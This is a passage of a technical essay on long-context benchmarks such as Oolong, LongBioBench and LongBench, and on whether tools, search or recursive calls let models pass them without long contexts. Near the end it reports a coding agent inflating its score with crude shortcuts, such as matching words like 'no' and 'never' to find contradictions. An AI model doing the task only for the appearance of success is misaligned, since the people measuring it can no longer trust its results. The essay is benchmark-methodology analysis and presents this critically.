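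The synthetic MRCR ranks these six models in almost the same order as LongBench v2, with a correlation of 0.90. LooGLE, which uses real documents, has a similar correlation with LongBench v2, at 0.87. BrowseComp Long also uses real text, but its correlation with LongBench v2 is close to zero. The two lowest-ranked models on LongBench v2 come second and third on BrowseComp Long. Six models are too few for firm conclusions, but using real text is evidently not enough to make two benchmarks agree.

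In *LongZero* (2026), rankings also depended on the benchmark. The paper compared three ways of training models to reason over long inputs on five benchmarks, including LongBench v2 and AA-LCR, Artificial Analysis's test of reasoning across long real documents. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the paper's own method scored best on every benchmark except AA-LCR. For Qwen3-8B, it tied for best on AA-LCR but did not come first on LongBench v2.

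### Oolong

*Oolong* has a synthetic half and a real half. Both require a model to combine information from many parts of the input, so it is the closest of these benchmarks to passage counting on real material.

The synthetic half uses short texts from existing classification datasets, such as messages that are either spam or not. The model sees the texts with dates and user names but without their labels, and has to work out facts about the whole collection. It might have to count the spam messages, or answer questions about particular users or about changes before and after a date. To make sure each text was easy to classify, the researchers removed examples that both GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick got wrong. Inputs range from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, with 400 test questions at each length.

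The real half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons. Fans have recorded every dice roll and spell by hand, and their records supply answers to questions about totals that would otherwise take many hours to check. One episode averages 55,000 tokens, and the longest inputs contain 24 episodes, or about 1.3 million tokens. Players joke, discuss rules and sometimes revise what happened, so a single line doesn't always show whether a roll counted. The transcripts and the fans' records are both public, so some of them may be in models' training data.

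Most models scored below 50% on Oolong at 128,000 tokens. The researchers attributed the difficulty to finding and combining the relevant items, not to classifying each one. At similar lengths, the benchmark's real and synthetic halves were about equally hard overall, but some models did far better on one than on the other. DeepSeek R1 beat GPT-5 nano and o4-mini on the real half but scored below the guessing baseline on the synthetic half. It often tried to label every text in its reasoning and ran out of tokens. In a sample of 2,400 of its replies, 56.3% gave no answer, and in 26.6% it debated whether the task was possible.

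Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same problem to a lesser extent. It was among the best models on the real half but fell behind on long synthetic inputs, where it increasingly exceeded its output limit. More reasoning didn't reliably help other models either. High reasoning effort beat low effort for GPT-5 nano only on short inputs, with little difference beyond 64,000 tokens.

Part of the decline with length may come from the scoring, because Oolong bases partial credit on the absolute size of the error, regardless of the correct total. With a 5% error, a model misses a correct answer of 20 by 1 and still earns most of the credit, but it misses a correct answer of 200 by 10 and earns almost none. A model with the same percentage error at every length would therefore score much lower as the totals grow.

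### LongBioBench

In LongBioBench, Yang and colleagues hid one fictional biography among many others. Each biography gives six facts about a person, such as a birth date, a hobby and a university. The simplest questions require the model to find one fact about one person. Harder ones require it to rank people by age, calculate an age difference or find two people whose ages differ by a given amount. A program makes up the people, so no model can know the answers from training. Both models that Yang and colleagues tested without the biographies failed.

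Yang and colleagues tested 18 models on 800 items per task, with inputs of 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. Nearly all the models were close to perfect at 2,000 tokens, except at finding two people with a given age difference, so the declines on the other tasks at longer lengths weren't caused by an inability to do the tasks. GPT-4o and two Qwen2.5 models scored above 85% overall on the retrieval-style tasks. The best score on the reasoning tasks was 66.5%, although these needed only simple arithmetic or linking a few facts.

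Across 12 models at 128,000 tokens, LongBioBench scores had a correlation of 0.853 with HELMET scores. That is encouraging for a fully synthetic test, although with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.55. Yang and colleagues contrast this with a correlation of 0.559 for Ruler, but as they word it, that figure is the correlation between LongBioBench and Ruler, so it doesn't show how well Ruler predicts HELMET.

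Yang and colleagues found that out-of-place needles are easier by moving the same needles into essays by Paul Graham. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-1M's scores by 7.9 points for retrieving one fact and by 28.3 and 88.9 points in harder versions. They conclude that models exploit the mismatch between needle and essay. But the gains could also come from removing hundreds of rival biographies, since they show elsewhere in the paper that a higher density of distractors lowers scores. A test that hides fictional biographies of one kind among real biographies of another could separate the two explanations.

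Yang and colleagues' most useful result for judging retrieval scores comes from testing versions of Qwen2.5-7B saved while its developers extended its context window from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. Retrieval improved quickly and by a large amount, peaking after about 4,000 training steps. Multi-step reasoning improved only slightly and stayed around 10%, while the model became worse at citing sources and at declining to answer when the information was missing. Correlations between models can't show that retrieval can improve this much without similar gains in other skills, because a better model is often better at everything.

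### Control and realism

The main advantage of synthetic tests is that their failures are easier to explain. Du and colleagues could measure a model's ability to recite a problem separately from its ability to solve it only because they knew exactly which text mattered. With a government report, researchers would first have to establish which sentences a good answer needs, and people might disagree about that.

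The time needed to write questions about real documents is a fairly weak reason to use retrieval and counting tests instead, at least for shorter documents. Three doctoral students wrote the 350 questions in LongBench's MultiFieldQA at about five minutes each, or roughly 29 hours in total. Writing questions that depend on a whole novel, and checking the answers, would take much longer.

The argument for realism is that test designers can control only what they have thought of. Real transcripts, for example, contain revisions, jokes and vague references that a designer might leave out. *Oolong* points out that Ruler uses artificial text and questions, and that MRCR asks for things few users would want, such as the second poem on a topic. *LongBench Pro* uses only natural documents, in English and Chinese, but also classifies its questions by how much of the context they require, which recovers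 some of the explanatory power of a synthetic test.

Training experiments show that synthetic tasks and tasks with real documents share some skills. Xiao and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-distill-32B on about 4,000 synthetic problems, and its average over six benchmarks, two of them at least partly synthetic, rose from 46.3% to 54.0%. In *LongZero*, models practised on questions about fictional worlds in fairly short texts. Qwen3-4B-Thinking then improved on every benchmark, including ones with questions about real Wikipedia subjects and much longer inputs. Some of the gain could come from better general reasoning rather than better reading.

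Such training may also make synthetic scores less useful as predictors. If a developer trains a model on thousands of problems that resemble a retrieval test, the model's score on that test can improve more than its ability to handle a report or a contract. The correlations from HELMET and LongBioBench come mostly from models that could not have been trained for those particular tests, and they may not hold for models that were.

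## Can the tests be passed without a long context?

A task can come with a long input without requiring a model to have all of it in its context at once. Someone adding up a box of receipts, for example, has to look at every receipt, but only one at a time, while keeping a running total. *You don't need long context* makes this distinction in its definitions. It calls a task "long-input" if it comes with a large amount of material, whether the software puts all of it into the model's context or lets the model open parts of it.

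LongBench's two passage tasks have long inputs, but neither requires the whole input at once. Retrieval depends on only one of 30 passages, and counting depends on every passage but requires comparing only two at a time. These tests usually put the full text in the prompt, so the model has to work with a long context, but a model with tools can avoid this.

### Counting with a program and retrieving with a search

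Suppose the passages of a counting item are in a text file and the model can write and run programs. A short program is enough:

1. Split the file wherever a new paragraph label begins.
2. Delete the labels, because "Paragraph 1" and "Paragraph 3" would make two copies of the same passage look different.
3. Compare the next passage with every passage stored so far. If none is identical, store it and add 1 to the count.
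4. Repeat step 3 until no passages are left, then print the count.

In the toy example, the program stores the kiwi and Danube passages, skips the second kiwi, stores Kepler, skips the second Danube and prints 3. With 50 passages it makes at most 1,225 comparisons, which take a small fraction of a second. The model's context only has to hold the question, a few lines of the file, the program and the printed number, which come to a few hundred tokens instead of about 14,000. A model that can't keep a tally of ten items could score 100 this way, if the answer key gives the number of different passages actually present.

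In the retrieval test, a search tool can rank the 30 passages by their similarity to the summary, using shared words or embeddings. The model then reads the top three, about 1,200 tokens, and picks one. If the summary shares few distinctive words with its source, the model can instead read the passages one at a time and check each against the summary.

A near-perfect score from such a model shows that it can write a simple program or use a search tool. The score is little evidence of long-range attention, because no step requires attending to anything more than about a thousand tokens back. The program is the better method for someone who just wants the right count, but it works only because LongBench repeats passages word for word. If the repeats were paraphrases, the program would count each one as new, and the model would have to read the passages itself.

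### Selective reading on seven benchmarks

*You don't need long context* tests selective reading, in which a model searches or opens parts of a stored document instead of taking it all in at once. Each input was stored as one or more text files. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol could use standard search commands and a reading command that returned at most 8,000 characters at a time. In one example, the model had to translate a sentence from the Kalamang language using a grammar about a million characters long. It searched for a word from the sentence, then read 36 lines around a match.

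When a conversation reached a set length, the model wrote a recap and continued in a new conversation that contained only the task and the recap. This is called compaction. In the runs below, it began at 12,000 tokens, except on the needle test, where it began at 36,000.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, baseline | Opus 4.5, selective | GPT 5.6 Sol, baseline | GPT 5.6 Sol, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
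| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Needle in a Haystack | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| Ruler | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| Counting-Stars, all numbers right | 65.1 | 81.2 | 76.6 | 81.2 |
| BABILong | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

The first three use mostly real documents. LOONG asks questions that depend on several financial reports, legal cases or research papers at once. The other four are needle-style tests. BABILong, for example, hides short facts in the text of books and asks questions that require combining them. Across all settings, the change from the baseline ranged from −0.4 to +40.0 points for Opus 4.5 and from +1.0 to +30.9 for GPT 5.6 Sol. For these ranges, Counting-Stars was scored by exact match. When scored by the share of numbers it recovered, GPT 5.6 Sol gained only 0.4 points on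 that test, from 99.3 to 99.7.

The largest gains are hard to interpret because some inputs were too long for the baseline. The paper lists a context window of 200,000 tokens for Opus 4.5, but the Ruler inputs had 256,000 or 500,000, and the paper does not explain how the baseline handled the excess. Its token totals suggest that even GPT 5.6 Sol, with a window of 1.05 million, did not receive all of the BABILong text. BABILong has 550 questions at five lengths, from 64,000 to 1 million tokens. If each length has 110 questions, the longest ones alone total 110 million tokens, but the baseline runs on all 550 questions used only 72.1 million input tokens for Opus 4.5 and 69.4 million for GPT 5.6 Sol. Part of the gain may therefore come from text that the baseline never received, as with the truncated inputs in LongBench.

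The LongBench v2 row has a different problem, because the baseline models seem to have read selectively too. If they did, this row mostly shows that compaction did little harm. Per question, the baseline took in about 35,000 new tokens for Opus 4.5 and 18,000 for GPT 5.6 Sol, whereas inputs averaged 188,000 tokens across the 200 questions that Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) drew from the same benchmark in *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*. Their paper has a cleaner comparison, in which GPT-5 scored 61.5 on LongBench v2 when it read the text from a file through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 61.0 when the text was in its context, with overlapping windows for the longest documents.

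The AA-LCR and Counting-Stars inputs fit comfortably in both models' context windows, but selective reading still raised Opus 4.5's scores by 19.0 and 16.1 points, and GPT 5.6 Sol's by 1.0 and 4.6. On AA-LCR, both models wrote about 3,000 tokens per question when they read selectively, compared with fewer than 500 in the baseline. On LOONG, Opus 4.5 went from about 190 tokens per question to 4,200, and GPT 5.6 Sol from about 60 to 8,600. Some of the improvement on AA-LCR and LOONG could therefore come from extra reasoning rather than the shorter context. Both models wrote less on Counting-Stars, so extra reasoning can't explain their gains there.

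These problems affect the size of the gains more than the main finding, which is that both models did well on all seven benchmarks with at most 16,000 tokens in context (48,000 on the needle test). The researchers conclude that such tasks don't require long contexts, but acknowledge that their evidence doesn't prove a short context is enough for every task.

A task probably needs a long context in practice if any paragraph may bear on any other and no keyword shows which ones do. An example is finding every contradiction in a long report. A model with a short context could in principle compare the paragraphs two at a time, but a report with 1,000 paragraphs has 499,500 pairs, so this would take a lot of computation.

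### When the search misses the text

Selective reading depends on finding the right parts, and several studies suggest that systems often fail to find them. Banerjee and colleagues tested a common kind of search pipeline, which cuts documents into chunks, ranks the chunks by similarity to the question and gives the model only the top few. Each question required two to four facts from different news articles. The top ten chunks contained at least one of the necessary facts for 82% of questions but all of them for only 19%.

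A search that finds each fact about half of the time would produce a gap like this. With three facts, it would find at least one in $1-0.5^3$, or 87.5%, of cases, but all three in only $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. A complete count is harder than a single lookup for the same reason.

With those ten chunks, GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly, compared with 86% when it received a long input. Banerjee and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't equal, because the search had to cover all 609 articles, while the long input contained every article the model needed plus 20 others.

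They also ran a fairer test, in which both methods used the same 11 research papers. All five models did better with the full papers, although each individual gap is uncertain because there were only 38 answerable questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 scored 0.605 with the full papers and 0.553 with the better of two search pipelines, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.697 and 0.566. The questions identified a paper by its first author or a few words of its title, and a paragraph from the middle of a paper usually contains neither.

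Something similar may have happened in an early test on LongBench itself. *A Guide to Improving Long Context Instruction Following on Open Source Models*, a 2024 article from the AI company Scale, compared Llama-3.1-8B on full inputs with two search pipelines built around the same model. The model did better with full inputs on passage retrieval in both English and Chinese, which surprised Scale because search pipelines were supposed to be good at this kind of task.

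But the chunks were only 200 characters long. An average LongBench passage has about 310 words, or roughly 1,900 characters, so the pipeline would cut it into nine or ten chunks, and only the first would include the paragraph number. The search may have found the right text without the number that the model had to output. If so, a pipeline that kept each passage whole would have done better, and the result is stronger evidence about chunking than about search in general.

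Scale also reports that retrieving more chunks helped on counting. That makes sense, since every passage matters for counting and a search for the most relevant chunks can miss some. But Llama-3.1-8B scores close to guessing on counting even with the full input, so any improvement there is weak evidence.

These pipelines search once, while the models in *You don't need long context* could try synonyms, read around a match and search again. This probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results. Banerjee and colleagues did not test pipelines that rewrite the query. Cao and colleagues found that adding a search tool could make a coding agent worse. On questions about 100,000 web documents, Codex scored 88.5 with its ordinary file commands, 84.0 with an added embedding search and 78.5 with an added keyword ranker. With either tool, it used its own search commands less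 often.

Repeated searching hasn't completely solved the problem. *ContextBench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents find the parts of a program they need, reports that four leading models still struggled to find them.

### Models that call themselves on parts of the input

Search can't replace reading when every part of the input matters and a program can't evaluate the parts by their wording. *Recursive Language Models* proposes a way to read the whole input without a long context. The software stores the input as a variable in a programming session and gives the model only its length and opening. The model writes code to inspect the text and split it up. The code can also call a language model on each piece, store the replies and combine them. The main model receives only short excerpts of what the code prints.

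For LongBench's retrieval task, the code could loop over the 30 passages, ask a model how well each one fits the summary, and return the number of the best match. If the counting task used paraphrases instead of exact copies, the code could ask the model whether the two passages in each pair say the same thing.

The table shows GPT-5's results on four tasks. In the last column, the code could call the smaller GPT-5-mini on pieces of the text.

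| Task | Input length in tokens | Text in context | Code only | Code and model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about program code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Questions about 1,000 web documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| Oolong | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Oolong-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

GPT-5's context window in these tests was 272,000 tokens. The zero in the web-document row shows only that none of those inputs fit. The two Oolong rows are more informative because their inputs did fit.

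On Oolong, code without model calls did worse than reading the text directly, because keyword rules classify texts by meaning poorly. Adding model calls raised the score to 56, 12 points above direct reading. But with only 50 questions, each score has a standard error of about 7 points, so the gain could be luck.

The gain on Oolong-Pairs is far too large to be luck, even with only 20 questions. The task is to list all pairs of entries that meet a condition. This list can be very long, and a model that can't use code to assemble it has to write it out token by token. Some of GPT-5's failure without code may therefore come from the length of the output rather than the input.

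The method can make results worse when the task is easy. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the experiment with two open models. On a simple needle test, DeepSeek v3.2 scored 100% with the text in its context, 85% as a recursive model, and 70% when the models it called could make further calls of their own. The average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 and 344.5 seconds, respectively. In one failure, the model was asked for the "special magic numbers" in the text and answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

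Each condition had 20 questions and a single run. Three failures in 20 could be chance, but six probably are not. Wang also reports that recursion raised DeepSeek's score on short Oolong inputs from 0% to 42.1%, but the 0% is misleading because the model had found answers in the baseline run and explained them at length instead of using the required form. Kimi K2's score on the same inputs fell from 86.6% without recursion to 60.0% with it.

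### What a test report should state

Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the synthetic half of Oolong in several ways, and Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, added another. Each score comes from about 200 questions, with inputs of up to 4 million tokens:

| How GPT-5 got the input | Score |
|---|---|
| Repeated searches with an embedding tool | 31.4 |
| The ten best chunks from one search | 45.5 |
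| Full text, in overlapping windows if over 200,000 tokens | 59.2 |
| Recursive language model | 64.4 |
| Coding agent with the text in a file | 71.8 |
| Coding agent that starts other agents | 81.4 |

The same model scored anywhere from 31 to 81, so "GPT-5's score on Oolong" means little by itself. The coding agent scored 71.8 partly by using rough shortcuts. In one case, when asked to find the user with the most contradictory pairs of sentences, it wrote a program that looked for words such as "no" and "never". Lumer and colleagues tested a system that gives entries to other agents, which can read them and have their own tools. Its accuracy was at least 93% for inputs up to 16,000 tokens but between 53% and 67% from 1 million tokens upward, so dividing up the work did not remove the effect of length. Each length had only about 15 questions.

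A report should therefore first state how the model got the input. *PRO-LONG* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, distinguishes a model's "accessed" state, the text in its context at a given step, from its "accessible" state, which it can reach only through tools. For a counting item in a file, the accessible text might be 14,000 tokens and the accessed text 500. The report should also state whether inputs that exceeded the window were truncated, skipped or split into windows, since these choices can produce quite different scores.

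When a model works in several steps, one figure for context length is not enough. *You don't need long context* distinguishes peak length, the length of the longest single conversation, from total length, the combined length of all conversations for a task. On one LOONG question, GPT 5.6 Sol compacted its work 61 times. Its peak length stayed below 16,000 tokens, but its total length must have been around 700,000.

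Outside these benchmarks, success on a large body of code also does not show that a model used a long context. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* found that successful runs by software agents usually stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. Longer runs succeeded less often, but length may not have caused the failures, since hard bugs probably take longer to fix.

The report should also list the tools, including any other models the system could call. The agents in the system Lumer and colleagues tested could search the web, for example, which matters for a benchmark built from public datasets. The report should also state whether thinking mode was on, what the output limit was, how many replies reached it and how many tokens the model wrote per question. Without the token count, readers can't tell whether selective reading helped because it shortened the context or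 because the model reasoned more.

A sufficient description of the test conditions for LongBench's counting task could be as short as "all passages in the prompt, no tools, thinking on, limit of 16,000 output tokens, 2% of replies cut off". A score of 98 under those conditions would be good evidence that the model can work through about 14,000 tokens of text. If the passages were instead in a file and the model could use Python, the four-step program could produce the same score.
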